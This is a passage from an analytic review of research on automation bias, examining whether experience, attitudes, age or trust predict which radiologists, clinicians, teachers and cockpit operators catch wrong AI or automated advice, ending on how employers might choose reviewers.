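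Knowing about AI also doesn't seem to make people better judges of their own work with it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments by Daniela da Silva Fernandes and colleagues in which people used ChatGPT on logic questions from the US law school admission test. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, they scored 3 points better than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by 4 points. People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, and the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings.

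Overconfidence doesn't always lead to more reliance on AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation depends on people being overconfident about AI, but Horowitz and Kahn didn't measure that overconfidence separately from exposure to AI.

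In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), most of the AI's advice was wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with access to the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Rewarding accuracy made people seek the advice less and answer more accurately.

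## Clinicians and teachers: does professional experience predict who catches AI errors?

West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public sample did, but the groups differed in more than professional training. Medicine allows a cleaner test of professional experience because researchers can give junior and senior clinicians the same scans with the same AI output.

### What 140 radiologists gained from AI

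In an experiment published in 2024, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without an AI's help. For each X-ray, they estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. When they had the AI's help, they also saw its probability for each finding. 107 of the radiologists read 30 cases with the AI and a different 30 without it, while the other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways. All of them had seen examples of the AI's predictions before starting.

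The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the one they took as the truth. If the truth was 80 and the radiologist answered 65, the error was 15. Each radiologist's gain from AI was then

gain = average error without AI − average error with AI

Gains ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points, a sizeable spread for a group whose errors without AI ranged from 6.1 to 14.2, with the middle half within 2 points of each other. The researchers pulled each person's estimate toward the average before splitting the group in two, so that luck would not exaggerate the differences. The half that gained more cut their error by 0.47 points on average, and the other half did 0.36 points worse with AI than without it. If someone could predict perfectly who gains more, the gap between the two predicted groups would therefore be 0.83 points.

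Professional background did not predict gains nearly as well. After the readings, 136 of the radiologists reported how many years they had practised, whether they specialised in chest radiology and whether they had used AI tools before. The researchers used a regression on all three answers to predict each radiologist's gain, then divided the radiologists into two groups by predicted gain. Those predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, while those predicted to gain less gained 0.09. None of the three answers predicted overall gain on its own either. The results were the same when the researchers measured how well radiologists ranked patients with a finding above patients without it.

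This does not prove that experience makes no difference. Both averages have a margin of error of about 0.32 points. If those errors are independent, the true gap between the groups could be more than 0.4 points in either direction, so the three answers might still predict about half as well as a perfect predictor. The researchers also split years of experience at the median of six, which puts radiologists in their eighth and thirtieth years in the same group.

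They then tested whether less skilled radiologists gained more from AI. Measuring skill and gain on the same cases can make it look as if they do, even when they don't. Suppose two radiologists both have a true average error of 10. By luck, one scores 12 without AI and the other scores 8, and both score 10 with it. The first seems to have gained 2 points and the second to have lost 2, so AI appears to help weak radiologists and harm strong ones. When the researchers measured skill and gain on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error went with 0.36 points more gain. When they measured skill on one set of cases and gain on another, the relationship was no longer significant.

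Skill did predict how accurate people were with AI. The researchers sorted the data into five bins by error without AI, again using separate cases. Average error with AI rose steadily from 8.0 in the best bin to 14.9 in the worst.

An employer choosing reviewers cares more about how accurate they are with AI than about how much AI improves their accuracy. A veteran who reads X-rays well with or without AI gains nothing from it but may still be the best person for the job. The researchers tested whether years of experience predict improvement from AI, so experience may still predict accuracy with AI.

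### Twelve wrong mammogram ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the AI is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists were told was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

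| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Correct ratings out of 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Middle | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many ratings right as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of their ratings wrong.

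The advantage seems to come late in a career. The least experienced and middle groups differ by only 5 points, which is less than one standard error if the groups were of similar size. The least and most experienced groups differ by 26 points, which would be more than four standard errors even if the most experienced group had only five people and the other 22 were split evenly between the other two groups.

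Dratsch and colleagues also measured how far suggestions that were too high pulled the ratings up. Their index of bias averaged 4.0 in the least experienced group, 2.4 in the middle group and 1.2 in the most experienced. The least experienced group differed significantly from both the middle group (p = 0.044) and the most experienced group (p = 0.009).

Every radiologist saw the AI's suggestions, so these results can't separate resistance to the AI from skill at reading mammograms. If novices would have misjudged the same 12 scans without the AI, the wrong suggestions did them little harm.

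A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared nine readers' performance with and without AI. They looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on brain scans from 20 patients. On some scans, the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm. Without AI, the least experienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, the middle group in 18 and the most experienced in 19. With the AI's false marks on the screen, the counts were 7, 14 and 19.

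The inexperienced readers therefore dismissed these features as well as the veterans did until the AI flagged them. This is fairly clear evidence that experience can protect people from a wrong suggestion as well as help them read the scan. But the 30 readings per group probably came from three people reading ten scans each, so one suggestible novice could account for much of the drop.

### Why experience mattered in one experiment and not the other

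The results on mammograms and chest X-rays are compatible, mainly because the researchers measured different things. In the mammogram study, Dratsch and colleagues separately reported accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The chest X-ray researchers related experience to the average effect of all the AI's output, most of which was good.

The AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth for about 82% of the chest X-ray judgments, and in those cases it cut radiologists' errors by 0.7 points. Less accurate predictions increased their errors, and the increase grew as the predictions got worse. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, radiologists were 17 points further from the truth with it than without it. So these radiologists were also badly misled by bad output, but AI errors that large came up in only 371 of some 215,000 judgments. If less experienced radiologists had lost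 34 points of accuracy on those judgments and more experienced ones had lost nothing, the two groups' average gains from the AI would still have differed by only about 0.06 points, far too little for the experiment to detect.

People who resist the AI avoid its errors but also miss the gains from its good predictions, so an average can hide the benefit of resisting. A novice who goes along with the AI might gain 0.7 points on the 82% of predictions that are good and lose 2.5 points on the rest, which is close to what the experiment's averages imply. The novice's average gain would then be about 0.1 points, almost the same as the zero gain of a veteran who ignores the AI, although only the novice is misled when the AI is wrong.

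If the AI made fewer errors, the advantage of the most experienced group in the mammogram experiment would also be harder to see in overall accuracy. That group led the least experienced by 9.5 percentage points when 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. If 5% were wrong and everyone behaved as before, the lead would be 3.8 points.

The samples also differ. Dratsch and colleagues compared three levels of experience and found that most of the difference was between the most experienced group and the others. A split at six years would make that difference harder to see. But their study had only 27 radiologists, and the most experienced among them may have been unusual in other ways.

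The suggestions also differed. The chest X-ray radiologists saw probabilities from a real model and could adjust their own estimates slightly toward them. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers chose the suggestions, and a run of ten correct ones gave people a reason to trust those that followed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that simulated reading experiments like this one provide a signal that needs confirming and don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The mammogram figures are evidence that experience matters, but weaker evidence of how many errors a senior radiologist would catch in a clinic.

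Who appears to catch AI errors can depend on which decision researchers score, even on the same scans. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient, while an AI gave a risk estimate that was sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees got the category right despite a wrong estimate, they changed the plan to fit the estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. Scoring only the category would have missed many of the errors that affect patients.

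### Experience and attitudes across 45 medical studies

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what makes AI advice useful to clinicians. It includes 45 studies published from June 2013 to 1 May 2025, of which 34 looked at expertise. Most compared people by years of experience or level of training.

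Nine studies, including the chest X-ray experiment, found that experts and non-experts benefited similarly from AI. Six found that non-experts benefited more, and two found that experts did. Five studies found that experts agreed with AI advice less often in general, and another five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement.

Jackson and colleagues cite only two studies for the narrower claim that experts are less likely to follow wrong advice, and both support it. Their review excludes studies with fewer than 30 decision-makers, which rules out experiments as small as the mammogram and aneurysm experiments. They dropped 222 papers for this reason when they read the full texts. The cutoff makes the review more trustworthy on differences between people, but it also removes some of the experiments that planted errors and compared experience groups directly.

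Eleven of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes before they used the AI, but none tested whether those attitudes predicted performance. The review, which covered medical literature up to May 2025, therefore found no equivalent of the result that crowdworkers sceptical of AI missed fewer wrong emissions figures.

The 11 studies mostly examined whether clinicians accepted AI advice. Jackson and colleagues write in their discussion that attitudes guided acceptance in 10 of the 11, but their results section describes only five findings in that direction, two of them from the same study, and one study in which attitudes made no difference. Some of the "attitudes" were clinicians' confidence in their own ability. In three studies, researchers inferred an attitude from whether clinicians took advice more readily when they believed a human had given it, which comes close to using one measure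 of acceptance to predict another.

So clinicians who view AI favourably probably accept more of its advice, but the evidence is weaker than the figure of 10 out of 11 suggests. As with switching in the aircraft task, acceptance alone doesn't show who misses errors. In one of the reviewed studies, though, more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow advice that was wrong. Similarly, event planners who were confident in their own planning supplied more of the steps that the AI had left out.

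Experience and attitude are also hard to separate among professionals. In four of the five studies that compared them, experts found AI less helpful or trusted it less than non-experts did. One reason may be their past experience with similar tools. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot experiment on mammograms, cites a senior radiologist who said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with earlier detection software and might be prejudiced against AI. The researchers therefore recorded how much each participant had used such tools.

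The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study may have resisted wrong suggestions because they read scans better, because twenty years of false alarms had made them sceptical, or both. If scepticism is part of the explanation, experience has some of its effect by changing attitudes, as age can.

### Hiding the AI's wrong predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, collected nearly all the data needed to compare attitudes with demographics among clinicians. The review does not include their experiment, in which 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states each read nine cases of patients struggling to breathe. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination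 of the three, or none.

All the clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to use selective prediction, in which the system withholds predictions likely to mislead. When a prediction was withheld, clinicians saw a message that the model was deferring to them. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could withhold all the predictions they had identified as misleading. They also withheld a few correct ones to make the system more realistic.

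The table shows how often clinicians made the right treatment decision on the conditions for which the AI's predictions were only 10% accurate on average. A wrong decision in the middle column of figures therefore usually means that the clinician followed the AI's error.

| Clinicians | No AI | Wrong AI prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (259) | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% |
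| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% |
| Had used decision support tools (78) | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Had not used them (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points (p < 0.001). Withholding them recovered 5 of those points and brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI. But clinicians then failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed in a quiz that it wasn't one.

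Physicians train for longer than nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and their accuracy fell less when the AI was wrong (10 points against 18). Much of that difference arises because the nurse practitioners and physician assistants started out slightly more accurate than the physicians without AI. When the AI was wrong, they were only 4 points less accurate. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance because the groups were too small, and each group's accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

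When wrong predictions were on the screen, clinicians who had used decision support tools and those who had not were both at 52%. Experience with the tools seemed to help when the system withheld its predictions. But the clinicians who had used them were older, more often male and more often physicians, and any of these traits could explain the difference. The survey question asked about "a clinical decision support tool", which need not involve AI.

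Sánchez cites a trial with a similar finding about AI knowledge, in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice.

Jabbour and colleagues also asked clinicians for their age, sex and ethnicity, and whether they agreed that using AI to analyse medical images and diagnose disease could benefit their patients. They published summaries of these answers but did not relate them to accuracy. They could still run that analysis, but it would probably be inconclusive. Only 20 of the 259 clinicians disagreed, and 11 of those were in the group that saw wrong predictions. Those 11 would have made about 40 treatment decisions on wrong predictions, which gives their accuracy a standard error of at least 8 points, larger than the gap of about 7 points between sceptical and favourable crowdworkers. Clinicians also answered the question after the nine cases, which may have influenced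 their answers.

A proper test among clinicians would need a full attitude scale, given well beforehand, and enough real sceptics to compare.

### Teachers correcting wrong grades

Teachers may also soon check AI judgments routinely. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list next to the exercise showed whether each of the five answers was correct, so the teachers could work out the correct grade.

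The researchers randomly assigned half of the teachers to read that a colleague had given the grade and the other half to read that an AI had. They also randomly varied whether the grade was too harsh, for a student who had four answers right and deserved 8, or too lenient, for a student who had one answer right and deserved 2.

After seeing the exercise, each teacher gave their own grade. The outcome was the distance between that grade and the deserved one, so a teacher who kept the 5 scored 3 and one who fully corrected it scored 0.

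| Average distance from the deserved grade | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% (p = 0.003), after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, field and county. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points. Adjustment should matter little under random assignment, so this gap makes the size of the effect less certain than the p-value suggests.

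The label made no significant difference for lenient grades. The margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but in a separate analysis the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

Teachers stayed further from the deserved mark when the grade was too lenient, regardless of who had given it. Some may have noticed that the student deserved 2 and decided to be kind. The distance measure counts that as a failure to correct the error, so the grading task is a less pure test of error detection than the emissions task.

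The direction of the error also mattered for radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, where an AI that overstated the probability of a finding did more harm than one that understated it by the same amount. A reviewer's record on one kind of error may therefore be a poor guide to how they will handle the opposite kind.

Goulas and colleagues also compared the effect of the AI label across types of teacher. For harsh grades, the effect was significant among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). It was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those with lower self-rated literacy. The effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching.

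On this basis, the paper's significance statement describes younger, highly educated and tech-confident teachers as the most deferential to AI. The article itself makes this claim more cautiously, because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. It is also odd that age matters and teaching experience doesn't, since the two usually rise together. "Lower" technological literacy is a loose label too, because the median self-rating was 4 out of 5.

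More importantly, these comparisons don't show which teachers corrected the most errors. Suppose younger teachers end up 1.1 points from the deserved grade when the original grade is labeled as a colleague's and 1.5 points away when it is labeled as an AI's, while older teachers end up 1.7 points away in both cases. The AI label influences the younger teachers more, but they still grade more accurately than the older teachers under both labels. To choose reviewers, an employer would need to know each group's average distance from the deserved grade under the AI label, which can't be calculated from the effect of changing the label alone.

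Professional experience also had little chance to help in this task, because every answer was already marked right or wrong. A new teacher could work out the deserved grade as easily as one with thirty years in the classroom. Mammograms have no marked answers, so experience may help a senior radiologist see from the scan that a suggestion is wrong.

After the exercise, teachers rated the AI grader as less able, on average, than a human colleague in both the harsh and the lenient condition, yet they had left more of the AI's harsh error uncorrected. Goulas and colleagues attribute this deference to the AI label raising the perceived competence of the harsh grader, which conflicts with the average ratings in their own data. Perceived competence may still have played some part, but lower average ratings of the AI clearly didn't go with more correction.

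At the end of the survey, the teachers rated how fairly AI can grade and how willing they would be to let it grade, on scales from −5 to 5. The average was 0.03 for fairness and −1.03 for willingness, with standard deviations of about 3, so the sample included many sceptics and many enthusiasts. Goulas and colleagues report only these summary figures, not whether the ratings correlate with how fully each teacher corrected the grade. About 680 teachers saw an AI label, which is enough to detect a weak correlation, although they gave the ratings after the task and each corrected only one grade.

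## Operators monitoring automated systems: earlier tests of attitudes and age

By 1993, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were testing whether attitudes measured beforehand predicted missed failures in automated cockpit systems. They called it complacency when an operator checks an automated system too rarely and so overlooks its failures. The studies of clinicians and teachers didn't run such a test for AI errors.

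In one example, an airline crew reported that air-traffic control had told them to cross a certain point at 24,000 feet. The captain then changed a cruise setting in the flight computer, which erased the restriction, and neither pilot noticed until the aircraft was about to cross the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain blamed the crew's confidence in the computer.

### A questionnaire about cash machines and autopilots

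Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, introduced a questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. They expected a favourable attitude toward automation to cause trouble only when combined with another factor, such as heavy workload, fatigue or inexperience with the equipment. They therefore distinguished complacency potential, which a questionnaire might measure, from complacent behaviour.

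The researchers wrote 100 statements about automation, and four readers familiar with incident reports chose 20, including 4 fillers. A group of 139 undergraduates rated each of the 20 from 1 to 5. Total scores on the 16 non-filler statements could range from 16 to 80 and averaged 57.7, well above the midpoint of 48. The researchers then used factor analysis to group statements that people answered alike, which produced five groups.

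| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| General automation | "I often use automated devices" |
| Confidence | Automatic landing systems have made air travel safer |
| Reliance | Automated devices have made work easier in aviation and banking |
| Trust | An order placed by computer is more likely to be correct than one placed by phone |
| Safety | "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller" |

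Singh and colleagues saw the last four groups as components of complacency rather than general attitudes. But the examples read like favourable opinions of technology, similar to those in current scales of attitudes toward AI, and none is about how often a person checks a machine.

They reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 for the whole scale, which is hard to reconcile with their own factor analysis. The strongest factor had an eigenvalue (λ) of 3.05, meaning that it accounted for as much variance as about three of the 16 statements. For k statements with equal variances, that limits alpha to

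k / (k − 1) × (1 − 1 / λ) = 16/15 × (1 − 1/3.05) = 0.72

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave the 12 statements they could obtain to 475 workers on Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and found an alpha of 0.74, close to this limit. For the separate groups of statements, alpha was 0.71 for confidence but below 0.40 for reliance, trust and safety. Neither the original grouping nor a single factor fitted the answers well. Some statements were also out of date, such as those about video recorders and library card catalogues.

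### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

Researchers measured complacent behaviour with a flight simulation in which people did three jobs at once. They kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand, and they monitored an automated system that corrected faults on a set of gauges. When the system failed to correct a fault, they had to notice and step in.

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes how Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied the automation's reliability in four 30-minute sessions. The automation always corrected 14 out of 16 faults (87.5%) for one group and 9 out of 16 (56.25%) for another. For a third group, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. People with constant reliability noticed significantly fewer of the automation's failures than people with alternating reliability, and the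 problem appeared after only 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability.

Other researchers then tested whether the questionnaire could identify the people who missed failures. In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993), Singh and colleagues gave it to 24 non-pilots. Among those with high complacency scores, people with higher scores tended to detect a smaller share of failures (r = −0.42). The researchers called this relationship modest. It is also very uncertain, because if half of the 24 counted as high scorers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.20. Introversion was unrelated to detection. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who felt more energetic initially detected more failures.

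A larger study found a clearer difference, but attitudes toward automation may not explain it. In 2001, Prinzel, DeVries and colleagues split 40 undergraduates at the median complacency score, as Gawron (2019) recounts in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*. The high scorers did worse both at monitoring the automated system and at keeping the marker on target by hand. An overly favourable attitude toward automation doesn't easily explain poor performance on a manual task, unless both tasks suffered because of how people divided their attention.

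The high scorers may simply have been less attentive in general. In the same 40 people, complacency scores correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. The second correlation is surprisingly high, given that the complacency scale covers technology such as cash machines and cruise control. Because complacency and everyday lapses shared half of their variance, 40 people are far too few to show whether attitudes predicted missed failures separately from general inattention.

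The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues leaves a similar doubt, because no group checked the tables without AI. Prinzel and colleagues could at least use the manual tracking task to see how high scorers performed without automation.

### Asking people about monitoring

Merritt and colleagues also wrote ten new statements about using and watching automation while busy. The statements fell into two groups. One was about using automation to reduce workload (for example, "Automation should be used to ease people's workload"). The other was about how closely to watch it (for example, "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time").

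The two groups of statements correlated at only 0.14, so people who like handing work to a machine are barely more likely than others to think it needs little watching. A single attitude score could hide this difference, as it could for the West Point cadets, who were enthusiastic about AI but doubted its accuracy.

To test the new scales, the researchers asked the same 475 people how often they would monitor automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. The table shows how each scale correlated with the amount of monitoring people expected to do.

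| Scale | Correlation with expected monitoring |
|---|---|
| Belief that automation needs little watching | −0.38 |
| High expectations of automation | −0.25 |
| General propensity to trust machines | −0.15 |
| Belief that automation works perfectly or not at all | −0.09 |
| Original complacency scale | −0.08 |
| Willingness to use automation to reduce workload | −0.07 |
| Preference for multitasking | 0.00 |

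The original scale explained about 1% of the variance in expected monitoring, and the two new scales raised this to 14%. The belief that automation needs little watching also significantly improved a model that already included the five older measures. One sentence in the paper reverses the direction of this result, but the wording of the statements and the paper's discussion support the direction in the table.

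These data suggest asking reviewers specifically about checking rather than whether they like AI, but they don't show that the answers predict whether reviewers catch errors. Someone who has just said that watching automation wastes time will naturally say that they would watch it less, and Merritt and colleagues didn't observe anyone monitoring. They recommended testing the scale against eye tracking or the time people take to notice failures.

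### Trust and implicit attitudes at the X-ray screen

Merritt also worked on X-ray screening, in which people search images with the help of an automated aid. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, she and other colleagues gave people simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The researchers tested whether trust and liking, which matter for reliance on a single adviser, also matter when two advisers disagree.

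People often disregarded both advisers, which is a different problem from complacency. A more favourable attitude could improve accuracy among people who reject too much good advice, even though it might also lead them to accept more wrong advice.

Researchers in this area usually measure general attitudes as the propensity to trust machines, using statements such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". Because such statements capture only what people are able and willing to report, researchers have also tried to measure implicit attitudes, which are automatic positive or negative associations that a person may not be aware of.

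The best-known method is the Implicit Association Test. People use two keys to sort words or pictures as quickly as they can. "Automation" shares a key with "good" in one round and with "bad" in another. Someone with favourable associations should be faster in the first round. The score is the difference between the two rounds' average response times, divided by the standard deviation of that person's times. If a person averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 800 in the second, with a standard deviation of 200, the score is 0.5 in favour of automation.

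The score also depends on the comparison category. *Implicit Attitudes Toward Robots* (2016) used a version that compares robots with humans, so a high score could mean that a person likes robots or has negative associations with humans.

Implicit and stated attitudes don't seem to be interchangeable. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found a weak negative relationship between them among 53 people. A relationship that weak could easily arise by chance in such a small sample, but the result makes a strong positive relationship unlikely.

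In a 2013 experiment on trust in an automated system, Merritt and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to report accurately why they trust automation, and that researchers may need both implicit tests and questionnaires. Their conclusion is about trust, though, and someone can trust an aid and still notice that it has missed a weapon. An implicit test would be useful in choosing reviewers only if it predicted caught errors better than a questionnaire does.

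Researchers are still adapting the method. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) used it to measure soldiers' evaluations of two remotely piloted robots, because most research on acceptance relies only on self-reports.

### How strongly trust predicts behaviour

Patton (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed how people's stated trust in automation relates to how much they depend on it. She found an average correlation of 0.15 (given as 0.13 in her discussion), with trust explaining only about 2% of the variance in dependence. The published version of the review, Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also concludes that more trusting people don't necessarily depend on automation more.

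The average of 0.15 is the simple average of the 25 correlations Patton lists, although she describes it as weighted. Weighting them by the number of participants gives 0.16, which leads to the same conclusion. Sorting the correlations by type of behaviour is more informative than averaging them.

| Behaviour | Number of correlations | Range | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the automation that nothing is wrong | 9 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.21 |
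| Agreeing with the automation's alert | 10 | −0.22 to 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Choosing to use the automation | 6 | −0.23 to 0.71 | 0.07 |

Agreeing that nothing is wrong is the closest of these behaviours to missing a failure, and all nine of its correlations with trust are positive. But the averages are too close together to show that trust matters more for this behaviour than for the others. Several correlations also come from the same people. One study reported a significant correlation between trust and agreeing that nothing was wrong, but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and following alerts. That omission would slightly inflate the average.

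The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from only six people and has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.97, so it isn't good evidence that trust strongly predicts behaviour under some conditions.

Trust seemed to be a somewhat better predictor of where people looked. After leaving out a study that didn't track eye movements, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so more trusting people tended to look at the automation less. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the average comes from three correlations based on 41 people in all, two from the same 35 people and the third from the other six.

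Like changed answers in the aircraft task, dependence includes following good advice, so even a reliable correlation with it wouldn't settle who catches errors.

### Why a general attitude predicts so little

Patton included trust questionnaires of any type, given at any point in a study. An organisation that measures attitudes before people have seen the system has less specific information. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 studies and distinguished three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the task, the risks and the person's state at the time, and learned trust comes from experience with the particular system. A questionnaire about AI in general mainly measures dispositional trust, and a few days of work with a tool can change learned trust.

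Self-confidence also affects whether trust leads to use. In Patton's own experiments on managing a warehouse and identifying hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Suppose one operator rates their trust at 6 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 8, while another rates their trust at 4 and their self-confidence at 2. The second operator has more reason to use the automation, despite trusting it less.

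The situation can also matter more than either opinion. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students could let an automated system sort letters from numbers. About 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and use did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure. A busy operator may keep using a system they don't fully trust because doing the task themselves would mean neglecting something else.

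Noise in the measurement of behaviour weakens the correlation further. The observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the attitude score × reliability of the behaviour score)

When 44 of the original students answered the complacency scale again after three months, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.87. The behaviour score may be much less reliable. With only four errors per person, about two thirds of its variance may be chance, which would make its reliability 0.33. A true correlation of 0.28 between the scale and the behaviour would then appear as 0.15. More test items would bring the observed correlation closer to 0.28, but even a correlation of 0.28 would leave more than 90% of the variance unexplained.

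### Younger and older operators

We can learn little about age from the early simulations because most participants were students. Singh and colleagues' participants were aged 17 to 38, but most were close to 20. Older students and those with more education tended to have lower complacency scores, though the correlations were generally not significant. This pattern is consistent with the weak tendency for older people to be more sceptical of AI.

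Age could influence dependence through trust, but the correlations above suggest this influence would be very small. Even if age correlated with trust at −0.30, the product of that and the average correlation between trust and dependence (0.15) would be only −0.045. A substantial difference between younger and older operators would therefore need another explanation, such as eyesight, working memory, knowledge of the task or workload.

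Workload could even reverse the expected difference. In most of the studies Patton cites, people depended on automation more as their tasks became harder, although a few found the opposite. If the same tasks take up more of an older operator's working memory, they might follow faulty advice more often despite trusting it less. An experiment could separate these effects by adjusting task difficulty until younger and older people found them equally demanding, and by including a condition without automation.

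The emissions experiment and the nine-country aircraft task are better evidence on age than these simulations. But neither study measured workload or working memory, so differences in either could hide an effect of age or produce one.

### Comparison with recent work on AI

Later studies are also consistent with a weak link between general attitudes and behaviour. Beck and colleagues' data imply that the half of participants more favourable to AI missed about 7 percentage points more errors than the sceptical half. If individual missed-error rates had a standard deviation of about 26 points, as the errors of Beck's model suggest, the correlation is about 0.13, or 0.17 if missed errors rise steadily with favourable attitudes. Colombatto and colleagues found no significant link between general beliefs about AI and following its advice, and Kahn and colleagues found none between attitudes and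 following wrong advice. Both results are compatible with a correlation of this size.

Recent studies also support Prinzel's 2002 conclusion that confidence in one's own monitoring reduced the potential for complacency but also limited how people used automation to manage their workload. Similarly, the confident event planners supplied more of the AI's missing steps, although they did so with or without advice.

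The claim that people monitor well when they have only one job does not hold for checking AI output. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people only classified tissue samples, yet those with AI accepted many wrong labels on samples that people without it rarely misclassified. One likely reason is that an operator can see that a gauge is faulty by looking at it, whereas a reviewer who looks at a wrong label still has to examine the sample. Reviewers can save effort by skipping that step even when they have no other task.

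The evidence on early experience is mixed. Singh and colleagues drew on Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form an impression of something when they have no reason to examine it and keep that impression later. Early figures had no measurable effect in the emissions experiment, but early wrong advice did have an effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues when students received feedback.

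## Choosing reviewers

An employer who wants more AI errors caught could recruit sceptics, recruit from the demographic groups with the best record, mix people with different attitudes, test candidates on known errors, or keep the same staff and change the workflow. Attitude toward AI is only weakly related to missed errors, with a correlation of about 0.15 in the emissions experiment, but even a weak predictor can help when there are enough applicants to choose from.

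### What a weak predictor is worth

Suppose an employer gives every candidate a questionnaire and hires the top scorers. If scores correlate with performance at 0.15, someone one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire will perform, on average, 0.15 standard deviations above average. The expected improvement over hiring at random is therefore

gain = correlation × mean standard score of those selected × spread of performance

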